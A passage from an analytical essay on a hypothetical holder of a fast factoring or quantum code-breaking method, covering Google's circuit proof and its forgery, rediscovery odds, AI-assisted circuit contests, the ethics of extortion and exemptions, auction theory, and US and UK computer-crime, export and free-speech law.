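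The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. Google's simulator ran each secret circuit on 9,024 additions and checked every answer. It generated the tests from the circuit itself to keep Google from picking easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers more than 1% of the time would have at most a 1 in 2^130 chance of passing. The simulator also confirmed that one circuit needed no more than 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time to look up values in a table. That makes 81 million gates, within the published limit of 90 million.

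*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, notes that the proof does not cover the rest of the attack, which Google built from published techniques. Nor does it cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates low on a far larger machine than any in existence. Outsiders also couldn't examine the circuits for mistakes or further savings. Symbolic Software called Google's paper a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. The partial proof was still enough for the firm to change its advice and recommend that clients use post-quantum cryptography in all new systems.

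Within three weeks, Trail of Bits forged a better "proof" than Google's, for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan, a researcher there, found that an invalid code for an operation could make the simulator perform the operation without counting it. Another bug let the circuit erase information, which quantum gates can't do. Google fixed the software, and the bugs didn't affect its scientific claims. But the forgery shows how someone could use a bug to fake a capability. Cheating is much harder when the check is a single multiplication, so someone who can already factor large numbers should prove it by factoring a challenge number.

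The proof also had a weakness, which Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on elliptic curves, so anyone who could carry out the attack could forge the proof.

### The French match

Aaronson doubted from the start that the secrecy would help much, because other groups would know that a smaller circuit existed. The secrecy lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits on 1 June. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

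Multiplication uses the most resources when adding two points. Schrottenloher reduced the resources needed by running Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for finding common divisors, while recording each step, and then applying the recorded steps to another pair of numbers. This takes less memory than doing both at once. Google's researchers had published the idea a few months before their March paper, in work on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney says the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could "put two and two together", and had not expected the secret to last the year.

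Gidney thinks that such secrets would be hard to keep even without the earlier papers. Quantum computing is a small field, and announcing a hidden solution could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also helps them. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Violent people could also learn from a proof whose secret to extract. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

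Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees, and calls it a contradiction to hide a circuit while publishing the resources it needs. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* he adds that the exact figures gave everyone a target, but predicts that lawyers and security officials will instead conclude that a laboratory should reveal nothing. A seller with a public price list can't do that, so she has to expect the kind of attention Google got.

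We can't estimate r for a factoring method from one case. Google had improved a well-known algorithm using published parts, and a truly new idea might not have published parts for others to work from. But a seller would attract people who wanted a share of the money, whereas Schrottenloher had only a scientific reason to look.

### What AI adds

The Google paper withheld its circuits, but it also inspired a public contest to design better ones. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people and their AI agents took part, building on each other's published designs. The contest scored a circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates. By 26 July, eight weeks after the start, the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, but a version adapted to the harder task still used fewer qubits and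 gates than either of Google's circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, an author of the Google paper, is also an author of *ECDSA.Fail*, which published the better circuits.

The agents did not come up with the record-and-replay idea. Long and colleagues found it in contest entries only after Schrottenloher had published his version, though by then the contest had been running for just a few days and few people had joined. Once the agents had the idea, they quickly implemented and refined it. So AI can shorten the time between a hint and a working method, and a paid service supplies hints.

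AI can also make the first discovery. By December 2026, two AI companies had found similar weaknesses in encryption months apart. If a new model is good enough to find the method, all its customers get the chance to find it at about the same time, and models that anyone can download can find it soon after. The yearly chance r would then jump whenever a better model came out, and a holder who had kept control for three years could lose it in the fourth without warning.

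### When the odds get worse

Suppose the holder planned her schedule around a 12.7% yearly chance of rediscovery, but after seeing a new AI model she concludes that the true figure is 50%. The chance that she will still be the only holder after 50 months falls from 57% to 6%. The owners of $1,000 keys think they have those 50 months to prepare, so she should tell them at once that they probably don't. If she wants an 80% chance of remaining the only holder until people finish migrating, she can give them 20 months at the old rate but only about four at the new one.

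The seller should bring the migration deadline forward and keep her prices where they are. The targets already know from the price list that their keys are unsafe, so a cheaper service would bring them more attackers and hardly any new information. Each sale also gives rivals another clue, so she should consider stopping sales altogether, which would turn the plan into delayed publication.

Her financial interest, however, is to cut the price early. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 50%, she has a 5.6% chance of losing her monopoly each month, and she also loses sales as targets migrate. The sooner she expects a competitor, the more she gains by selling as many keys as possible now. An announced schedule is therefore least reliable when small targets most need it, unless someone else can prevent her from cutting the price.

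If a rival publishes the method, every key still in use is exposed that day. The seller would no longer protect anyone by keeping her own copy secret, and she would do more good by telling defenders everything she knows about which keys are affected.

A rival who sells results can do nearly as much damage. At month 20 the holder charges about $1 million a key. If the rival charges $900,000, he will take all of her customers, and she can win them back by charging $800,000. Since an extra result costs almost nothing to produce, the price could fall to a few dollars within weeks, and the dentist who expected to be safe until month 50 would be exposed before month 22. The two sellers could agree to follow the original schedule, but each would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement would not bind the next person to find the method.

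## When does selling access become extortion?

A seller who is losing customers to a rival could ask the targets for money instead. A bank might pay more to keep its key off the market than any thief would pay to get it. Whether this is extortion depends on which of four things she offers to sell.

She could sell the bank a *test* of its own key, to show that she can break it. She could sell an *attack*, which is somebody else's broken key. She could sell an *exemption*, a promise not to break the bank's key for anyone. Or she could sell an *early warning*, telling the bank which kinds of key are no longer safe before she tells the public. The paid service in the worked example sells attacks. Tests, exemptions and warnings sound more respectable, but a target has much more reason to buy them if the same person also sells attacks.

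### Offers and threats

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises the philosopher Robert Nozick's influential 1969 account. Roughly, one person coerces another by announcing a consequence that would make some choice less attractive, if the other person believes it and gives up that choice at least partly to avoid the consequence. If the holder tells a bank that she will sell its key next week unless it pays her $5 million, and the bank pays, the exchange meets all of Nozick's conditions.

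An ordinary sale can have the same form as extortion, since both attach a consequence to not paying. A travel agent's customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday. Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing what follows a refusal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Refusing an armed robber leaves a person worse off than they would normally be, but turning down a travel agent doesn't.

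By this standard, a seller who lets a thief buy an attack has made the thief an offer. She hasn't coerced the target, because she has proposed nothing to it. She has still wronged it, much as a locksmith wrongs you by copying your house key for a burglar.

Exemptions are harder to classify, because "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick would use whichever comparison the slave prefers, which makes it a threat. A price schedule creates the same ambiguity. Once the holder has announced that anyone can buy a hospital's key for $1 million at month 20, she can present an exemption as a favour because the hospital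 expects an attack, although it expects one only because of her announcement.

Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a standard book on coercion, adds that a threat coerces people only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The same letter could therefore coerce a hospital whose scanner accepts only the old encryption, but not a website owner who can replace her key in minutes.

*What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model*, a speculative essay, imagines an AI company that charges Google and Microsoft for a 90-day look at a dangerous model before release. The company makes no explicit threat, since it will release the model whether or not they pay. The essay still compares the deal to extortion, because the company created the danger and its customers can't get the information elsewhere or sensibly refuse to buy it.

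A factoring method differs from the model in that essay because the weakness in RSA existed before the holder found it, and somebody else might find it too. If she charges for a warning, she is more like a geologist who discovers a fault under a town and wants a fee to say where it is. Many philosophers would call that exploitation, meaning that she takes unfair advantage of a strong bargaining position. It comes closer to coercion if she has made the danger worse. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute islander who is offered work for a pittance. He thinks the offer is coercive if the employer has been stopping the islander from leaving, for example by preventing boat-building. A holder who sells both attacks and warnings about them is in much the same position as that employer.

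### Threatening to publish

The holder could also demand money for not publishing the method. This case is more puzzling because some people think publishing it is right.

In *Blackmail* (2011), the legal philosopher Berman starts from the rule that if you may do something, you may usually threaten to do it. An employee may resign, so she may threaten to resign unless she gets a raise, which Berman calls bargaining. When the act is wrong, so is the threat, and he calls that extortion. Blackmail is an exception, because the act is permissible but the threat is not. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) describes this as "two legal whites together make a black". For example, someone who learns of a man's affair may tell his wife, but may not demand $10,000 for keeping quiet.

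In these terms, threatening to sell a bank's key to thieves is extortion, because the sale itself would be wrong. Threatening to publish the method is also extortion if Jøsang is right that publishing without warning would be disastrous. If Hotz is right to welcome publication, the same threat is blackmail, and it is harder to explain why it is wrong.

Ginsburg and Shechtman object to blackmail because it wastes resources, in a 1979 economic analysis titled *Blackmail*, like Berman's. A blackmailer who spends $200 uncovering a secret and accepts $300 to keep it quiet has wasted $200 worth of effort. A laboratory that spent $200 million finding a factoring method and took $300 million to shelve it would waste $200 million. But as Berman points out, this doesn't explain what is wrong with blackmailing someone over a secret discovered by accident, and a mathematician might discover fast factoring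 by accident too.

The law professor James Lindgren argues that a blackmailer bargains with somebody else's chips. When a blackmailer threatens to reveal a husband's affair, the wife has a claim to know about it, and the husband pays the blackmailer to ignore her interest. The argument fits the holder of a dangerous capability well. If she ought to publish because the public would benefit, then she sells something she owes to the public when she takes money for silence. Berman objects that Lindgren never explains why using other people's leverage is wrong.

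George Fletcher, another legal theorist, emphasises that blackmailers can come back for more, which gives them lasting power over their victims. Someone with a compromising photograph can hand over the negative, but the holder can't hand over her knowledge of the method. Berman replies with a judicial nominee blackmailed on the eve of the confirmation vote. The nominee knows that the secret won't matter after the vote, so a second demand would fail, but the first is still blackmail. A bank that will finish migrating next week is in a similar position.

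In a later book, Nozick asked whether a buyer gets anything he would have lacked if the seller didn't exist. If your neighbour wants to build something that would spoil your view, you gain something by paying him to stop, but not if he drew up the plans only to get you to pay him to drop them. A holder who would otherwise publish tonight is like the neighbour who wants the building, but a bank can't know her intentions. Berman doubts that Nozick meant this distinction to justify criminalizing blackmail.

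British judges disagreed about whether selling exemptions was blackmail. Ginsburg and Shechtman describe the Motor Trade Association, which fixed car prices and lawfully kept a "Stop List" of sellers who ignored them, with whom its members would refuse to deal. In 1926 an association official offered to leave a garage off the list for £250. The garage owner took the letter to the police, and a jury convicted the official of blackmail. Two years later a judge in another case called the reasoning behind that conviction incomprehensible, and asked whether a man who took £1,000 not to build on his own land would have to give it back. In 1937 the House of Lords ruled that the association could demand money instead of listing someone if it had "some legitimate purpose other than the mere acquisition of money". A holder who sold exemptions to pay for hospitals' migration might claim such a purpose,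 but she would still be threatening something much worse than a refusal to supply cars.

The word *blackmail* also comes from the sale of exemptions. Raiders in the north of England took money, corn and cattle in return for leaving people alone, and a 1601 statute made both receiving and paying this "black-mail" capital crimes.

### How fear can pay better than sales

A seller can sometimes earn more by not selling. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) studied the sale of an object that harms the people who don't get it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, would each gain 10 from having the object and lose 30 if the other had it. Nobody gains or loses if the seller keeps it.

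If the seller sells the object to A, he will pay up to 40, because he will be 10 better off with it and would be 30 worse off otherwise. She earns 40 from A and nothing from B, because she has already done the worst she can to B.

Alternatively, she announces that if one of them refuses to take part, she will sell to the other. If both take part, she will keep the object and charge each of them just under 30. Each would lose 30 by refusing, so both prefer to pay, and she earns just under 60 without selling anything.

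If she sold the object to A, she could charge him another 10 for what he gains, but she could no longer charge B 30 for protection from A, so her total would fall from 60 to 40. She earns more by keeping the object whenever the total harm a sale would do to the others exceeds the buyer's gain. If each rival would gain 50 instead of 10, she would do better to sell, for 80. Keeping the object becomes more profitable as the number of rivals grows. With ten of them, each fearing a loss of 30, she could collect 300 by selling to nobody, but a sale would still bring only 40.

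The rivals would be better off if they both refused, since then nobody would pay and nobody would get the object. But under the seller's rules, anyone who takes part alone gets the object for slightly less than 10. Each rival therefore does better by taking part, whatever the other does. They might both refuse if they could pay each other to do so. Jehiel and colleagues find that such pacts usually benefit their members, but that a seller who expects one can design an auction that tempts some members to break it.

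The seller doesn't need to know exactly how much each rival wants or fears the object. In another example, two buyers each privately value the object at between 0 and 1, and each would harm the other by a random amount in the same range. The seller's best minimum price is 0.75, compared with 0.5 without the harm. She keeps the object 56% of the time, and even a buyer with no chance of getting it pays her 0.375.

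The title refers to Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia didn't want the missiles but feared that another country would get them. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debt. Jehiel and colleagues suggest that the aid and debt relief gave Ukraine an economic motive to disarm. Ukraine also had other motives, such as avoiding the estimated $5 billion a year it would have cost to maintain the arsenal.

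The model has one object and one buyer, whereas a holder can sell any number of broken keys. But a similar result holds for keys. Suppose two manufacturers would each pay 10 to read the other's mail, and each would lose 30 if the other read theirs. The holder can earn 20 by selling both keys, in which case each manufacturer pays 10 for secrets worth 10 and loses 30 from the other's spying. Or the holder can earn 60 by selling each manufacturer an exemption for 30. Either way, each manufacturer ends up 30 worse off than if the holder had never existed. In this example, extortion does no more harm to the targets than the attacks would, and it keeps their mail private. But it triples the holder's income, so it gives more people a reason to go into the business.

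Her threats work only if the targets believe that she will carry them out, and that she will leave them alone if they pay. But after collecting 60 for exemptions, she could still sell both keys for another 20. Ukraine could reassure people by destroying its missiles, but she can't forget how to factor. Joseph Isenbergh, whose work Berman discusses, argues that nobody will pay much for a promise of silence that courts won't enforce. Making blackmail a crime might raise the price, because a victim who has paid can report a blackmailer who breaks the promise.

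A seller of exemptions, like a seller of attacks, would want migration to go slowly, because a bank would stop paying for its exemption once it had migrated. In 1983 Richard Epstein imagined a company called Blackmail, Inc. that coaches its victims in keeping their secrets so that they will go on paying. The seller might similarly advise the bank to delay migrating and to say nothing to the customers whose money was at risk.

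### Buyers who demand ransom

The holder's customers may threaten people even if she never does. A customer who buys a hospital's key can send the hospital a demand for money, signed with that key to prove he has it. The hospital can replace the key, but he may already have read its patients' records, and he can demand money again next month.

Ransom brings exposure dates forward because it makes a key worth what the target will pay to avoid harm, which may be far more than a thief could earn in other ways. In the worked example, if the hospital's records would sell for $50,000 on the black market but the hospital would pay $1 million to keep them private, ransom moves its exposure date from month 33 to month 20. The change is greatest for targets such as therapists and their patients, whose secrets would hurt them badly if released but are of little use to anyone else.

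Some extortionists wouldn't need to buy a key. At month 19, someone could write to a thousand hospitals, threatening to buy their keys next month unless they pay him. The public price list makes this threat believable, and sending it costs almost nothing. Paying would be pointless because others could still buy the key, but a frightened hospital might pay anyway.

### Threats against the holder

Criminals could kidnap the holder or threaten her family. A government could imprison her, and it might have better reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long tradition, from Aquinas to Kant, in which the state may use coercion to stop people from harming each other. That would justify ordering her to stop selling attacks, but it less easily justifies ordering her to keep quiet and hand over the method, since the government might want to use it in secret.

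A seller who fears being kidnapped could arrange for the method to be published automatically if she disappears. This would deter anyone who wanted to be the only one with it, but encourage anyone who wanted it published. It would also threaten millions of people who have no part in the kidnapping. Berman cites nuclear deterrence as a rare case where it may be right to threaten something it would be wrong to do, and the seller would need a similar defence.

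A less dangerous precaution is for the holder to split the written method between three people in different countries, so that any two of them can reconstruct it. If she destroys her other copies, a thief who steals only one part can't reconstruct the method, though she will still remember it. This suits a holder who is waiting to publish better than one who is selling, because a working service needs the whole method on a computer somewhere.

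### Rules for a seller

The holder can limit extortion by charging everyone the same posted price for a broken key. The auction works by making a different threat to each rival, which she can't do if she never negotiates. With a posted price of 10 for either manufacturer's key, she earns 20 instead of 60. But the rule has to cover everything she sells, because a posted price for exemptions would still be protection money.

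A ban on selling exemptions would address that, but both sides would have a reason to break it. The target may suggest the deal. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* points out that when a blackmail victim makes the proposal, people commonly treat it as bribery and therefore permissible. The ban would have to apply no matter who proposes the deal. It could still allow free exemptions, such as a public promise never to break a hospital's key, because a promise nobody has to buy puts no pressure on anyone.

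An auditor could check for secret exemptions by ordering a random sample of keys and destroying the answers. A trustee could add a penalty by holding the profits until the schedule ends and confiscating them if the holder cheats. If the trustee has $500 million and the holder has a 10% chance of being caught, a secret exemption would cost her $50 million on average, so she should refuse a bank's offer of $30 million for one. Earlier in the schedule, when the trustee has only $100 million, the average cost is $10 million and she should accept. The penalty is therefore weakest at the start, when the richest targets have the most to fear. Requiring the holder to deposit her own money first would help if she has money to deposit.

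The strictest rule would let people buy only their own keys. Owners could prove a key was theirs by signing a fresh message with it. This would prevent both attacks and ransom demands, but it would leave the seller almost nothing to offer, since anyone with an RSA private key can already work out its factors. The seller could charge for a demonstration, but otherwise the plan would become delayed publication. The rule would also block some good uses. Ransomware gangs often lock their victims' files with a public key, and a hospital could recover its files by buying the matching private key from the seller. *Factor Man* has no such rule, and Gasarch reports that Sylvester Stallone sends in a 63-digit number to be factored.

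A fixed end date limits how long the holder can keep demanding money. An exemption bought at month 50 protects the buyer for at most ten months, because everyone gets the method at month 60. But if she can move the date, she can threaten all the targets at once by asking what they would pay for another year. To prevent this, she could give trustees a copy to publish on the set date, though the trustees would then need protection from thieves too. Nobody could then delay publication, even if hospitals needed another year.

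These rules work best together, and most of them depend on somebody being able to punish the holder.

### What publishing at once would change

If the holder publishes the method on the first day, she has no exemptions or early warnings to sell, and nobody can make her rivals bid against each other for it. There is also no reason to kidnap her for what she knows, because it is already public.

Once the capability is published, thousands of people can make ransom demands without buying a key. A therapist whose records weren't worth stealing when a key cost $1 million immediately becomes a target. She can't buy safety either, because one attacker's promise doesn't bind the others. This should discourage people from paying for protection, but it won't stop criminals from demanding money for records they have already copied.

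Publishing avoids extortion by the holder only if she doesn't ask for money first. Delaying publication leaves more time for deals, since a bank could offer to pay for a later date and she might be tempted to invite such offers. Even a well-meant private warning can look like a threat. Fortnow advised getting Google's attention by sending the company its own private keys. A letter that did this and mentioned a consulting fee would be hard to distinguish from a ransom note.

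## Which of the two plans would be legal?

No court has ruled on whether it is legal to sell the factors of strangers' keys, or to publish a method that breaks much of the internet's encryption. Lawyers would have to argue by analogy from statutes about stolen passwords and copied films, and from cases about morphine, metro tickets and the hydrogen bomb.

Factoring a number is not in itself a crime in the United States or Britain. Anyone can look up a public key, and the holder does the arithmetic on her own computer. Her legal trouble starts when she gives the factors to someone else.

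### Selling strangers' keys

The main American computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 USC § 1030). Its central offence is getting into a computer without authorisation. The seller never does this, though her customer does if he uses a key to log in to a bank's server. In December 2024 a federal judge held the Israeli spyware company NSO Group liable under the Act because its software had passed through WhatsApp's servers on the way to victims' phones. NSO had argued that its government customers did the hacking. Unlike NSO, a seller who emails someone two prime numbers doesn't access the target's computers.

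The Act also punishes anyone who "knowingly and with intent to defraud" traffics in "any password or similar information" that lets people into a computer without authorisation. Trafficking includes simply handing the information over. A private key that an administrator uses to log in is much like a password, but a key that only decrypts email is less like one. The seller could also argue that she deceived nobody, since she said publicly what she was selling. A prosecutor would reply that she knew what her customers would do. Both arguments are untested for factored keys.

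Another clause covers extortion by threatening to damage a computer or take information from it, and clearly applies to a customer who demands ransom from a hospital. It may not apply to a holder who sells exemptions, because she threatens to let somebody else break in. But the Hobbs Act, an older federal law, covers anyone who obtains property through the "wrongful" use of fear, and courts have long accepted that fear of financial loss counts.

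The seller's biggest risk is the ordinary rule against helping criminals. Federal law treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as though she had committed it. The seller must intend to help, and knowing that a customer plans a crime is not always enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as part of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order company that, despite official warnings about such sales, had kept selling a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month. A stranger's bank key is more like the morphine than the sugar, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to buy one.

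A public timetable would make her defence harder. If she has announced that a $1 million key becomes worth attacking at month 20, a jury is unlikely to believe that she had no idea why someone bought one in month 21.

She could sell to her own government more safely. The CFAA exempts the lawfully authorised work of American police and intelligence agencies, and some companies already sell them software flaws. Her legal risk grows as the price falls, because at $50 million a key her customers might all be agencies of her own government if she turned other buyers away, while at $1,000 most of them would be thieves.

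### Two primes as a burglar's tool

A British prosecutor would have less to prove. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, to supply, or offer to supply, an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for unauthorised access or for sabotaging a computer. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", so a text file containing two primes would count. The prosecutor would not have to show that the seller wanted anyone to break in or that she completed a sale. Her first reply to a customer would count as an offer, though her price list might not, since an English court held in 1960 that a shopkeeper who displayed a flick knife with a price tag had not "offered" it for sale.

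The same wording might also apply to someone who publishes the method. She would be supplying it to everyone, and she would almost certainly believe that criminals would use it. Nobody has established whether posting a mathematical paper counts as supplying an article, or whether the right to free expression would protect her.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has about 80 member countries, including Britain and the United States. Article 6 requires them to outlaw the sale of a "computer password, access code, or similar data" when the seller intends someone to commit a computer crime with it. Members may opt out of much of Article 6, but not this part. The treaty binds governments, so a seller has to worry about each country's own version. Germany's version, passed in 2007, alarmed security researchers, some of whom complained to the Constitutional Court. The court rejected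 their complaint in 2009 because it did not think the law covered programs with both good and bad uses. That reading might protect the sale of a factoring program, but probably not the sale of a file containing one bank's private key.

### Calculators and consoles

A seller could also face legal threats under copyright law. In 2009 a hobbyist named Benjamin Moody spent more than two months factoring a 512-bit RSA key that Texas Instruments used to approve operating systems for a calculator. He posted the factors so that owners could install their own operating systems. The company sent legal notices to people who reposted the factors, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). EFF replied that the law did not apply, and the company never sued.

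In 2011 Sony sued George Hotz, who advises putting a factoring method on GitHub, for publishing a key for its PlayStation 3. It sued under both the DMCA and the CFAA. The case settled within about three months, with Hotz accepting an injunction, so the court never decided whether publishing the key was illegal.

The DMCA bans offering the public any "technology, product, service, device" whose main purpose is to bypass a lock on copyrighted work. A service that broke console makers' keys would be an obvious target. The ban might reach much further, because almost every email is somebody's copyrighted work and encryption controls access to it. Appeals courts disagree about how broadly to read the ban. One court required some connection with copyright infringement in a 2004 case about garage-door openers, but another did not in a 2010 case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically.

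### If customers may submit only their own keys

Most of these problems disappear if the seller breaks a key only for its owner. The owner has authorised the work, so the seller is not helping with a crime and has no reason to expect one. The Budapest Convention expressly exempts "authorised testing". The service would be legally similar to penetration testing, which is an ordinary business, but hardly any owners would need their own keys broken.

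The own-keys rule is stricter than the law requires. A hospital is entitled to open files on its own computers that a ransomware gang has locked, even though it doesn't own the key. The seller could therefore ask what a key opens instead of who made it. She would have to check the answer carefully, since a thief could submit a bank's key and claim it belonged to a gang.

### The metro tickets

Serge Humpich, a French engineer, might have avoided a conviction if the banks' card consortium had asked him for a different kind of proof. In the late 1990s he worked out how payment terminals checked bank cards. Each card carried a signature made with the banks' 320-bit RSA key, which he managed to factor. In 1998 his lawyers offered to sell the consortium what he knew, reportedly for 200 million francs. The consortium asked for a demonstration, so Humpich made some cards, used them to buy books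 of tickets from machines in the Paris metro, and sent in the receipts.

The consortium complained to the police. In February 2000 a Paris court convicted him of forging bank cards and fraudulently accessing a computer system. It fined him 12,000 francs and gave him a suspended ten-month prison sentence, although a commenter under *Should you reveal a P = NP algorithm?* says that he was jailed. A few days later somebody anonymously posted the factors of the key online.

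The charges concerned the cards and the ticket machines, so the case doesn't show that factoring or warning a bank is illegal in France. He could have demonstrated the same skill without them, by factoring a new number chosen by the consortium. The case does show that a target's request for proof gives a holder little legal protection, particularly if she has also asked for money.

### Publishing as speech

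In the same blog post, Fortnow doubts that anyone could "get into trouble for revealing an algorithm you created", though he tells readers not to take legal advice from his blog. His doubt is mostly justified under American law.

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued. In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. They ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not a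 binding precedent, although people often cite it as though it settled the question.

Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government's interest in what the code does also matters. The following year, a federal appeals court in New York relied on this distinction between what code expresses and what it does when it upheld an order that stopped the magazine *2600* from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

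Those courts have therefore settled that code is speech, but not how much harm the government must prove before it can suppress a program. Explaining the method in words would be legally safer than publishing the program. In the 1990s the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book of encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. A holder could publish only a paper describing the method, though a competent programmer might turn it into working code within days.

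Similar arguments continue over AI models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models that anyone can download. A mathematical paper has a much stronger claim to be speech than a file of weights.

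### Stopping publication, or punishing it

The best precedent for stopping a publisher comes from 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge banned the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

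Congress has passed no equivalent law for code-breaking, so the government would have to rely on the danger alone. It would also have to get an injunction before the method was published. It learned of Morland's article because the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy for checking. A holder who posts her method without telling anyone leaves no time for an injunction, while one who announces the publication date two years ahead gives the government that long to seek one.

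The CFAA would be a poor basis for that injunction. In 2008 Boston's transit authority used it to get a temporary order against three MIT students who planned to describe flaws in its fare cards at Def Con. The authority relied on a clause about causing the "transmission of a program, information, code, or command". Ten days later, when the conference had already handed out the slides, another judge let the order lapse. He thought the clause was probably about sending things to computers rather than giving talks to people.

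A holder who publishes might still be sued afterwards. In 1997 an appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, for aiding the murders. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A holder who publishes so that people will replace their keys has a much better defence than one who hopes to cause chaos.

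British courts have been more willing to intervene. In 2013 the High Court temporarily stopped Flavio Garcia, a computer scientist at Birmingham, and two colleagues from publishing weaknesses in the chip that many Volkswagen car keys use. The judge thought they had probably relied on a leaked copy of a secret algorithm. They published the paper two years later with one sentence removed. A mathematician who worked only from public information would have a stronger case.

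### Secrecy orders and friendly requests

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure could harm national security. An inventor who breaks such an order can go to prison for two years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. Officials withdrew it within about two months, after he and his university protested. Neither plan requires a patent, so the holder of the capability can avoid these orders by not applying for one.

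The NSA has mostly had to rely on persuasion. In 1977 one of its employees, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. Martin Hellman, who had invented public-key encryption with Diffie, presented his work anyway. He also gave his students' talks, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. In the early 1980s the agency persuaded some researchers to send it papers before publication, but the arrangement was voluntary and faded away.

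In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. The activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online. A company with government business has reasons to cooperate that an independent holder lacks.

Publishing classified information about codes is a crime. But under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. It couldn't classify a mathematician's own discovery, though it might be able to if she made it under an NSA contract.

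### Exporting a method

Export controls restrict sharing a method privately with a foreigner much more than publishing it. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and their control list includes products designed to recover keys or decrypt messages. A holder who sold her program to a company in Paris would normally have to comply with licensing rules. If she published a paper explaining the method, the regulations would no longer apply to its contents. For encryption software to be exempt in the same way, she would have to meet further conditions, such as making the source code public and, in some cases, notifying officials by email.

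Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the exclusion reflects First Amendment values. In *Factor Man*, the hero auctions his algorithm to one company and later gives it to everyone. If the winner were foreign, he would, oddly, need permission for the auction but not for the giveaway.

The paid service is harder to classify because the method never leaves the holder's computer. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to cover remote access to controlled technology. A prosecutor might also argue that a broken key is itself controlled "technology", which the regulations define partly as information necessary for using controlled items. Sanctions are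 a clearer obstacle because they already forbid Americans to sell many services to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a paid AI service. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to powerful AI models up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). The order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). It also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers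 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

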